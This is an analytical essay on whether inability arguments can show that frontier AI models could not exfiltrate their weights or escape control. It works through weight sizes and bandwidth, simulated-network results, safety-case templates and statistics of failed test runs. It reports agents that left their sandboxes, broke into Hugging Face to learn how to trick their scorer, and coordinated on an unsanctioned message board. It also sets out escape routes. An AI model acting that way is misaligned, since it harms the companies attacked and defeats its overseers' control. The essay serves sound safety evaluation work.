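Frontier weights are hard to move unnoticed because the files are so large. In 2024, RAND estimated their size in terabytes and expected it to grow, which makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. The shortest transfer time is the file size divided by the outgoing data rate. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one at a gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

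A model could first shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes (the same file, compressed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

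Because the weights are large, copying them out over a slow connection takes days or months, which gives the developer time to react. A fast connection leaves almost no time, so RAND includes hardware limits on the outgoing data rate at SL4. Its experts disagreed about these limits more than about most measures. Some considered them incredibly useful and not very disruptive, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

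Both sides could be right about different companies. A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount of text a deployed model has to send its users. Suppose a service sends a billion tokens a day (a token is about four characters of text). That is roughly 4 gigabytes, so at the lowest workable limit a terabyte of weights would take 250 days to send, even if the model took over the whole channel. A service that sends a trillion tokens a day needs a limit of at least 4 terabytes a day, which would let the same weights out in six hours. But such a service has many servers, and if each had its own limit, the model would have to take over a lot of them at once, which somebody would be more likely to notice.

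SL2 has no hardware limit on outgoing data, only logging and monitoring. At that level, the size of the weights helps prevent theft only if someone spots the transfer and stops it in time.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A model has to reach weights before it can move them, and simulated attacks on company networks give some idea of how well models can do that. Taking over the simulated corporate network in AISI's "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles in a separate set. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes these results as a step up in a field where performance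 was already improving quickly.

AISI reported that, in May, a later version of the same model finished the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. But the small sample hardly matters when the limit is one in a thousand. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate, and even 7% is 70 times the limit.

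The success rate on a long attack can also rise very suddenly. Suppose the 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other. A model that got each step right 81% of the time would finish about one attempt in a thousand (0.81³² ≈ 0.001). At 96.3% per step it would finish 3 in 10, and at 98.4% it would finish 6 in 10. So a developer could see almost no completed attacks from one model and then see its successor succeed more often than not. That successor could be a later version of the same model. AISI points out that such versions can meaningfully change AISI's estimates, so a claim of inability based on one version may not hold for the next.

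These simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring, so their security may be well below SL2, which requires both logging and people who can respond. AISI is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency*. Exfiltration also requires moving the weights out of the network. An attacker in full control could presumably read the files, but these results don't show that a model could send out a terabyte undetected. The Palisade agents transferred 119 gigabytes in their replication experiment, but between undefended machines.

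### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI has tested a different ability, breaking into well-protected systems. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets when it adds safeguards, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in two ways. It reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

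OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for its model Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra meets the threshold, the first model OpenAI has placed there. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

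Neither condition mentions weights. But RAND advises defenders at SL3 to assume that an attacker may know of flaws they don't, and it recommends the four layers of SL4 against attackers who know of many such flaws. By OpenAI's account, Astra therefore has an ability that RAND associates with attackers much more capable than those SL2 is meant to stop. A developer with such a model could hardly claim that the model couldn't get past basic security measures.

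OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies on safeguards and on tests of how the model behaves, not on a claim that it lacks the capability. OpenAI writes that its safeguards have to cover harmful actions by the model itself, during internal development as well as after release. In August it strengthened the protection and encryption of weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

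The designation is still a yes-or-no judgement about breaking into hardened systems in general. It doesn't measure how often Astra would succeed against the network that holds its weights, so it doesn't give the probability of exfiltration.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked real companies during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

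According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the public internet from sandboxes meant to keep them off it. At Hugging Face, they ran commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories, credentials and some private data. They changed one private source repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live systems. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data.

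OpenAI's public summary doesn't list any model weights among what was exfiltrated, but it doesn't explicitly rule that out either. Afterwards the company moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. One private file that the agents took from a user's account was 731 megabytes, and a terabyte is almost 1,400 times as large.

Outside investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Because the agents weren't trying to steal weights, the attack isn't evidence of whether they would have succeeded. It is also unclear from OpenAI's summary how many more barriers lay between administrator control of a research cluster and the weights.

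The independent evidence is thinnest for the agents' takeover of the research cluster on 19 July. The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, for information about the takeover.

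The evidence is much stronger for basic security measures. OpenAI's test environment had isolated containers, restricted network access, automated alerts and staff on call. These are the kinds of measures that make up SL1 and SL2 on RAND's scale, although nobody outside can grade the environment properly. OpenAI describes the systems that the agents broke into as hardened production environments. Agents got past the defences of both companies within days. One clear success is enough to refute a claim that models of this strength can't get past such defences, but we can't estimate a success rate because there is no sensible way to count the attempts made by hundreds of agents.

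GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller role, reproducing one of the attacks on Hugging Face's servers and copying some private data. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, so a rating below the top level doesn't show that a model would stay inside a network.

Most capability evaluations would also have missed the collaboration between agents that made the attack so effective. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI hadn't set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided the work and shared what they found, which OpenAI believes took them well beyond what any of them might have achieved alone. A test that runs one agent at a time doesn't measure what agents can achieve together. Some agents that came across the board recognised the activity as hacking and refused to take part, but this made little difference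 because about 700 others went ahead.

The size of the weights protects them only if the developer reacts before the file can be sent out, and OpenAI reacted slowly. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage and repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, twelve days later. In twelve days, a steady 10 megabits per second would transfer about 1.3 terabytes. The agents might still not have been able to send out their weights in that time, because they would first have had to reach them, and so much traffic might have set off other alarms.

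OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company tested the monitoring on a case it already knew about. Even if OpenAI is right, this supports a control argument, not a claim of inability.

Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens more across the major companies. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. This evidence is about sandboxes, so a developer can accept it and still argue that its weights are much better protected, but it then has to show what that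 protection is.

A developer could directly test whether its model can steal weights from its network. RAND's measures for SL4 include regular automated and manual attempts to get the weights out, and the developer could run the same exercise with its own model as the attacker. It would put a file of random numbers, as large as the real weights, behind the real protections and tell the model to get it out. Repeated failure there would be much better evidence than failure on a simulated network, but the result would apply only to the network as it stood on the day of the test. OpenAI warns that production systems change rapidly and that gaps open up through human error or through several small, seemingly unrelated changes. The developer would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it changed the network in a way that mattered, as well as whenever it trained a new model.

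## The argument from inability, premise by premise

A model that fails to get a dummy file out of its developer's network has failed one test. To conclude that it couldn't escape at all, the developer needs premises that connect the test with every other way out. Clymer and colleagues set these out in general form. In their version the testers are a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and the tests are proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them should also fail at the real thing. The argument has six premises:

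1. The red team has listed the routes by which users or the model could cause the harm if nothing restrained the model.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks can't follow any of the listed routes.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at the tasks.
5. The model will go on failing throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
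6. The red team is about as good as users and the model at finding routes.

If the first five premises hold, the model can't follow any route on the list. The sixth must cover the routes that aren't on the list. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some, so they ask only that the team be competitive with anyone else who might be looking for them. For escape, that includes the model itself, and they suggest testing how well it plans.

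The proxy tasks in their examples are much easier than the routes to harm they represent, so failure at a task is meant to show that the model can't carry out the matching route. For a model that replicates across the internet and makes a profit as it goes, the task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For a model that breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal weights, the task is to spot weaknesses in a login system after the testers have supplied the relevant information.

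### From premises to evidence

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into claims specific enough to test. In their main example, the model must not enable a person without technical training to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can test that directly, so they replace it with a claim about scores on two sets of hacking puzzles, and they must then justify the replacement. They also attach "defeaters" to the claims, specific reasons why the evidence might not be enough. The table pairs their claims with the six premises.

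| Premise | Claim in the cyber template | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list covers the routes | The chosen scenarios include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Risk analysis by outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Failing the tasks means failing the routes | The puzzles and the pass mark reflect real attacks | Trials with people of known skill, expert estimates | Testers have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly at |
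| The model fails the tasks | The model scores below the pass mark | Test results, independent review | Errors in running or reading the tests |
| Fine-tuning brings out the ability | The testers drew out as much ability as the scenario requires | Records of prompts, tools and fine-tuning, outside audits | A state may have better training data than the testers |
| The model will go on failing | The developer will notice new kinds of attack and respond in time | Monitoring, a plan to revise the case, a plan to take the model offline | Harm may come first, and withdrawal is costly for the developer |
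| The testers are inventive enough | The testers keep up with the best techniques | Tracking of public leaderboards for AI agents | Some people keep their improvements secret |

The template doesn't require developers to test every scenario. They test at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to manage more sophisticated ones. This saves a lot of work but assumes that models and people find the same things easy. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, disputed this in Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, pointing out that a medical exam predicts a human's ability as a doctor much better than a model's. In the Palisade experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4 was far better at breaking into machines than at installing a model on them, although many system administrators could install the model and very few could break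 in.

The template has no tests for kinds of attack that nobody has seen before, and relies instead on monitoring and on the developer's ability to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't effectively take an open model offline, because other people have copies. The same is true of a model that has escaped with its weights, so this part of the template would be of little use against the harm in question.

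They also chose a threshold in words. They argue that connecting test results to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that is not yet achievable. As future work, they propose giving each claim a probability and using these to calculate the probability of the top-level claim. A developer who says "below 0.1%" is connecting test results to a number, which they declined to do.

### Why the argument works for a weak model

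The argument can still be a good one despite these problems. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It can continue a piece of text for a few paragraphs, though it often loses track of the subject, and it can't reliably follow an instruction. The red team may have overlooked a route, but every route requires a long series of correct commands, which GPT-2 can't produce. The testers may have prompted it badly, but better prompting couldn't give it that ability. For GPT-2, several of the six premises could be somewhat false and the conclusion would still be true.

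The margin of safety is the distance between what a model can do and what the harm would require. If it is large enough, a developer doesn't have to get every premise exactly right. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, applies the same reasoning to comparisons between models. If a new model seems far from a dangerous level, even a significant measurement error wouldn't mean it was actually close, but a small rise in benchmark scores could matter for a model already near that level.

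Evaluators can measure the margin by testing whether a model can do easier versions of the dangerous task, or by giving it help. When Barnes and her colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4, they corrected mistakes that they expected later training to remove. The model was bad at browsing, so a human described web pages to it and clicked on buttons for it. With this help, the model got past one obstacle but failed at another. Filan suggested calling this a soft upper bound, and Barnes broadly agreed, though she said the lack of fine-tuning access had greatly limited the work.

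For GPT-2, a probability below one in a thousand seems safe.

 

### METR's case for GPT-5

GPT-5 is a harder case because it was among the strongest models of its time. METR evaluated it before its August 2025 release and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create a risk of rogue replication, in which a model gets its own resources and evades shutdown.

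The main evidence was GPT-5's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates how long people take on each of its software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating success rate to task length. GPT-5's time horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at 80%.

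"Incremental" originally meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR later decided to define the limit by time or computing power instead, to avoid circularity. Its November 2025 report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, therefore considered what OpenAI might have within six months. The successor's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data to get a range of growth rates and assumed that OpenAI might have had similar models 60 days before release. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Because other methods were possible, METR set an upper bound of 20 hours.

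METR judged that even a model at that bound would fall short. The model would still fail half of 20-hour tasks, and a rogue agent would need to be far more reliable while fraud investigators and police were looking for it. Agents also tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR gives no horizon at which replication becomes feasible, so its threshold rests on a judgement that the necessary horizon is above 20 hours.

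A rough calculation shows how this relates to one in a thousand. Suppose that GPT-5's odds of success fall with task length along the curve through its two published figures:

odds of success = (2 hours 17 minutes ÷ task length)^0.83.

| Task length in skilled-human time | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 14% |
| One working month (170 hours) | 2.7% |
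| One working year (2,000 hours) | 0.35% |
| Four and a half working years (9,000 hours) | 0.1% |

The lower rows extend the curve far beyond the tasks it came from, so they are unreliable. The shape of the curve is also disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises the measure and fits other models to METR's data. But the table does show that a horizon of about two hours doesn't make a 20-hour task nearly impossible. To put GPT-5's chance of success below 0.1% on this evidence alone, a developer would have to argue that escape is as hard as a software project of several years. Escape might be that hard against active opponents, but then much of the low risk would be due to the opponents, and the coding tasks don't include any. METR called the threat "very unlikely" and gave no probability.

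Some of the premises also depend on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and didn't verify independently. The company told METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also supplied confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says the company's review didn't change any. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that a similar set of assurances raised METR's confidence in the GPT-5 results. That seems reasonable for METR, which could ask questions, but an outside reviewer can't check the confidential information.

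To test its result, METR counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the successor's horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. It also estimated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent reached only about 10 hours on the full task set, so the tasks might not have distinguished a model at the 20-hour bound from a much stronger one.

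The conclusion about GPT-5 looks right, since it made no working copies in the later Palisade experiment. But GPT-5.4, which came out within the six months that METR's projection covered, succeeded in a third of its runs. This shows how quickly the margin at a single step can disappear, though it doesn't refute METR, whose threat model also includes surviving against defenders.

### Missing routes and avoidable steps

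METR's assessment covered two threats, rogue replication and a large acceleration of AI research. It left out sabotage by models inside AI companies, partly because METR had found it hard to decide what an assessment of sabotage should cover. Goemans and colleagues ask how a developer could know that it has identified all the relevant scenarios, and call this uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

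A missing route matters most if it is easier than the listed ones. Pan and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind test in which an agent writes a worm that sends requests to a language model over the internet and uses the answers to break into more machines. The worm carries no weights, and its hosts need no special chips. This is a weaker form of escape than a model running on its own copied weights, because whoever runs the language model can cut off the worm's access. But testers who checked only whether a model could move and install a huge file of weights would have missed it.

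Models can also work together. The Frontier Model Forum warns that assessments usually examine one model at a time, while attackers could combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents collaborated, which OpenAI hadn't planned for. This also counts against the premise that testers are as inventive as the model.

Even if the list is complete, a proxy task may test something the model doesn't need. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments, which test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks a skill the action is assumed to require. Testing whether a model can open a Mechanical Turk account is clearly indirect, and a model that fails may have other ways to get money or computers.

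Even small doubts about whether a model needs a tested capability to escape can push the risk above the limit. Suppose the testers are certain that a model can't pass an identity check, but think there is a 5% chance that it could avoid the check, and that it would then escape one time in ten. The risk is 0.5%, five times the limit.

Fixing this requires testing the alternatives too and showing that the model would fail at every one. Finding every alternative is much the same job as finding every route, so the premise about proxy tasks is only as reliable as the list of routes.

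Google DeepMind designed its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to tolerate some error. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) explains that, according to the case, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives, so lacking either would be enough to make it safe. If a developer put the chance of each ability being present at 3%, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.09%, just under the one-in-a-thousand limit.

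The two claims probably aren't independent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's case, objects that both rest on the same proxy evaluation method. If one fault in the method hid both abilities, the chance could be as high as 3%. The paper lists many such objections that "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" and says there is a strong case for removing the inability branch, so that the argument rests on the safeguards.

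### Lower bounds and margins

Another objection applies to every proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but if it fails, someone may still find a prompt, scaffold or form of training with which it succeeds.

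Their best evidence comes from a test of buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory space can hold. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first score was far below what the model could do, and no one could have known this from the score alone.

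Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem worse for escape than for misuse. To assess misuse, testers have to draw out a model's abilities better than attackers can, which is difficult but possible in principle. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human has drawn out. (Whether models hide abilities on purpose is a separate problem.) A model that narrowly fails each part of a task might also learn what it lacks while it works.

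One reply is that failures can be strong evidence without being proof if there is a margin of safety, meaning that the improvement needed for success is much larger than any seen so far. No test of GPT-2 proves an upper bound either, yet people don't worry that it will escape. Barnes, who told Filan that "We don't have good evidence of upper bounds", also reported that outsiders had found fewer new abilities in GPT-4 after its release than her team had forecast. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's own coding scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's. So jumps like the one from 5% to 71% may be unusual. But even if they happen with only one model in fifty, a claim that risk is below one in a thousand has to allow for them.

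Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far if they mean that failure is never strong evidence, but they are right about models that are close to being able to escape. The reply also requires knowing how far a model is from the level of ability at which escape becomes feasible, and developers mostly don't know this. Tests measure only the model's ability, and METR had to rely on judgement to set the level needed for escape. Barnes called the lack of a good scale for dangerous capability the biggest bottleneck in this work. Without such a scale, a developer can say that a model improved by half an hour on METR's measure, but not what fraction of the remaining distance that was.

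### What inability can still cover

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Lawrence Chan of METR said developers would then switch from arguing that a model can't do dangerous things to arguing that it can't do them while people are watching it closely.

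The prediction was right about the direction but a little early for rogue replication, since METR could still make a respectable inability argument in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, could usually install a working copy, and OpenAI's case for releasing Astra no longer relied on inability. Clymer and colleagues had expected something like this in 2024, when they rated inability arguments as strong for weak models but poor at scaling to stronger ones, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably also replicate at a profit.

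The argument still works for models well behind the frontier. A developer can compare a small new model with an older one that people have studied for years. If the new model is clearly weaker across the relevant skills, the older model's record supports the argument. The comparison helps less if the new model is weaker on average but better at breaking into computers.

For frontier models, the argument from inability now works only for particular routes to escape, not for escape as a whole. One of these is surviving for months while people try to remove the model. Nobody has shown a model doing this, and METR had good reasons to doubt that the models of late 2025 could. But METR based that conclusion on coding tasks and a six-month projection that has since expired, so a developer would need a new argument for each new model.

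The hardware needs of the largest models rule out another route more firmly. Such a model can't run a full copy of itself at a useful speed on an ordinary office computer, however skilled it is at breaking in.

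## How much a run of failed attempts proves

A developer whose model fails every attempt at a good test of one escape route still has to estimate how likely the model is to succeed. Ten failures in ten attempts are far too few to show that the risk is below one in a thousand, even if each attempt took a day, because a model that succeeds one time in four will also fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

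### The limit after no successes

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more of a coincidence a long run of failures would be. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit:

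upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Highest plausible success rate (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 47 | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| 86 | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 4,603 | 0.07% | 0.10% |

The Fudan group gave each model ten trials, so a model that failed all of them could still have a success rate of up to 26%. GPT-5 made no working copies in 47 runs of the Palisade experiment, so its success rate could still be as high as about 6%. A model that failed each of *RepliBench*'s 86 tasks once could have a success rate of up to 3.4%, if one could treat the tasks as 86 tries at the same thing.

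With 95% confidence, 2,995 failures and no successes show only that the chance of success on a single attempt is below 0.1%. Keeping the total risk across 1,000 independent attempts below 0.1% requires a success rate of about one in a million per attempt, and showing that with the same confidence takes almost 3 million failures and no successes.

The 95% means that if a tester applied this rule to many models whose true success rate was just above the limit, she would wrongly pass at most 5% of them. It doesn't mean that a model that passes is 95% likely to be safe. The share of passing models that are dangerous depends on how many were dangerous to start with. A developer that wants to claim a justified degree of belief below 0.1% therefore also needs some view, formed before the test, of what the model can do.

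### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics makes that view explicit. The tester writes down a prior, which is what she believes before the test, and then calculates what she should believe after it. Suppose she starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), which falls to 0.1% after 998 failures. The chance that at least one of the next m attempts succeeds is

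m / (n + m + 1).

After 998 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is still 50%. An evaluator would have to see about a million failures to bring that chance down to 0.1%.

Hardly anyone holds that prior, since it implies an even chance of success on the very first attempt. A more realistic tester thinks that the model either can't do the task at all or can do it with some success rate s in this test. After n failures, her odds that the model has the ability are

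odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − s)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of failures that would bring her probability that the model has the ability below 0.1%.

| Success rate of a capable model in the test | Prior of 1% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 10% | 22 | 53 | 66 |
| 1% | 231 | 550 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,311 | 5,518 | 6,904 |

The number of failures needed depends less on the tester's prior than on how often a capable model would pass the test. A tester who starts at even odds needs about three times as many failures as one who starts at 1%, but if a capable model's success rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, the number needed rises several hundredfold. So a developer needs only ten runs instead of thousands if it has good reason to think that any model able to escape would pass the test about half the time.

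That assumption is doubtful for long tasks such as AISI's 32-step simulated attack, where a model can do well at each step and still rarely finish. Real models do pass through a stage where they succeed only rarely. Claude Opus 4, for example, made a working copy in only 6% of its Palisade runs.

### Trying the test on a capable model

Evaluators can find out how often a capable model would pass a test by giving it to a model known to be capable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this a positive control and argues that nobody can tell how much a failure proves without it. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, but its central results are short pieces of algebra that anyone can check.

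Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, for a fixed testing budget. For a run of n failures, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ,

where q₁ is the chance that one trial brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ is the same chance if its risk is acceptable. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failure makes the odds nine times lower. If both are 90%, a failure changes nothing, because the procedure works on safe and dangerous models alike.

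A run of clean results proves little when the behavior being tested for is rare. In one of Kaur's examples, a dangerous model misbehaves 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05% of the time. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts (the size of a widely used set of harmful requests), the odds that it is the acceptable one rise by a factor of only 1.3. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, those odds have to rise by a factor of 100, which takes 9,203 clean results.

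These results are pessimistic partly because they compare a model with a 0.1% success rate to one with a 0.05% rate, which is nearly as dangerous. If the alternative is instead a model that can't do the task at all, 520 failures shift the odds by a factor of 1.7 rather than 1.3. A tenfold shift still takes about 2,300 failures, down from 4,600.

A good positive control helps much more. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is as good at replication as Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81% of its runs on the Palisade task. If the new model failed that task twice, the odds that it is as good would fall by a factor of almost 28. But this works only for an ability that some available model already has. Opus 4.6 can serve as a control for copying a model onto a weakly protected machine, but no available model can serve as one for surviving several months of attempts at removal.

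### Runs that fail for the same reason

All of these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated runs are independent in the sense that the model makes fresh random choices each time, so 3,000 runs give a good measure of how often this model, in this scaffold, succeeds at this task. But the developer wants to know about escape in general, which includes other tasks, other prompts and users with better scaffolds. The runs are not independent evidence about that, because they have almost everything in common. A single cause, such as a fault in the scaffold or a model that deliberately fails tests, could account for all 3,000 failures.

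Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling. If the runs come in groups of m similar ones, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then the tester should divide the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Suppose a developer does 3,000 runs, 25 on each of 120 tasks. If ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the runs count as about 880 independent ones, so the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. If all 25 runs on a task always end the same way, the 3,000 runs count as 120 and the limit is 2.5%. Kaur says the correction is only an approximation, but it shows why a developer gains more from new tasks than from repeats. Kaur also says that almost no published evaluation gives the figures needed to apply it.

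Human testing raises a similar problem. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert as a single trial when each attempt is based on the result of the one before. A second trial requires a different expert who starts from the beginning without the first expert's notes. One such trial can still be stronger evidence than hundreds of automated runs if the expert would nearly always succeed with a capable model.

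### What thousands of runs would cost

Realistic escape attempts take much longer than answering a prompt. If each attempt lasts a day, 2,995 of them take 8.2 years one after another, or a month with 100 running at a time. Assuming the model and machines together cost $200 per attempt, the total is about $600,000. Somebody also has to check that the failures were real and not due to a broken test, which at an hour per attempt adds a year and a half of work for one person.

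A large AI company could afford to show that a single attempt succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. But showing that the chance of any success across 1,000 attempts is below 0.1% would take about 3 million runs, which would cost $600 million on the same assumptions. The test would take 300 days with 10,000 runs going at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 four months after GPT-5.1, so the model would be out of date long before the test ended.

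The runs also have to differ from one another to count separately. Building one realistic test network is expensive, and building thousands of different ones would probably cost far more than the runs.

### Splitting the task into steps

A developer might try to save runs by testing each step separately. Suppose an escape takes five steps, and the model fails each of them 11 times out of 11. This puts the success rate at each step below 25%, with 95% confidence. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is at most 0.25⁵, or just under 0.1%. The developer seems to have shown that the risk is below one in a thousand with 55 runs instead of 2,995.

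But if a model that gets through one step gets through them all, the chance of completing all five is the same as the chance of completing one. Eleven failures at one step leave that chance at up to 25%. Since every run tests the same thing in this case, the developer can pool the results, and 55 failures lower the limit to about 5%. However, 55 attempts at the whole task would have given the same limit, so splitting the task has not lowered it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in reliability engineering that shows the same for components whose failures may depend on each other in any way.

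Multiplying the probabilities of two steps gives the chance of completing both, provided the second probability is for runs that completed the first. But testers usually start the agent at the second step from a state they have prepared, so they measure how well a typical run does there. A run that completed the first step by itself might not be typical.

For example, suppose the agent finds a good approach in one run out of 50 and then gets each step right 90% of the time, while in all other runs it completes no steps. Each step, tested separately, succeeds 1.8% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the five steps gives an estimated chance of about one in 530 million that a run completes them all, but the true chance is 1.2% (1/50 × 0.9⁵), twelve times the limit of one in a thousand. A tester would see 55 failures in a row more than a third of the time.

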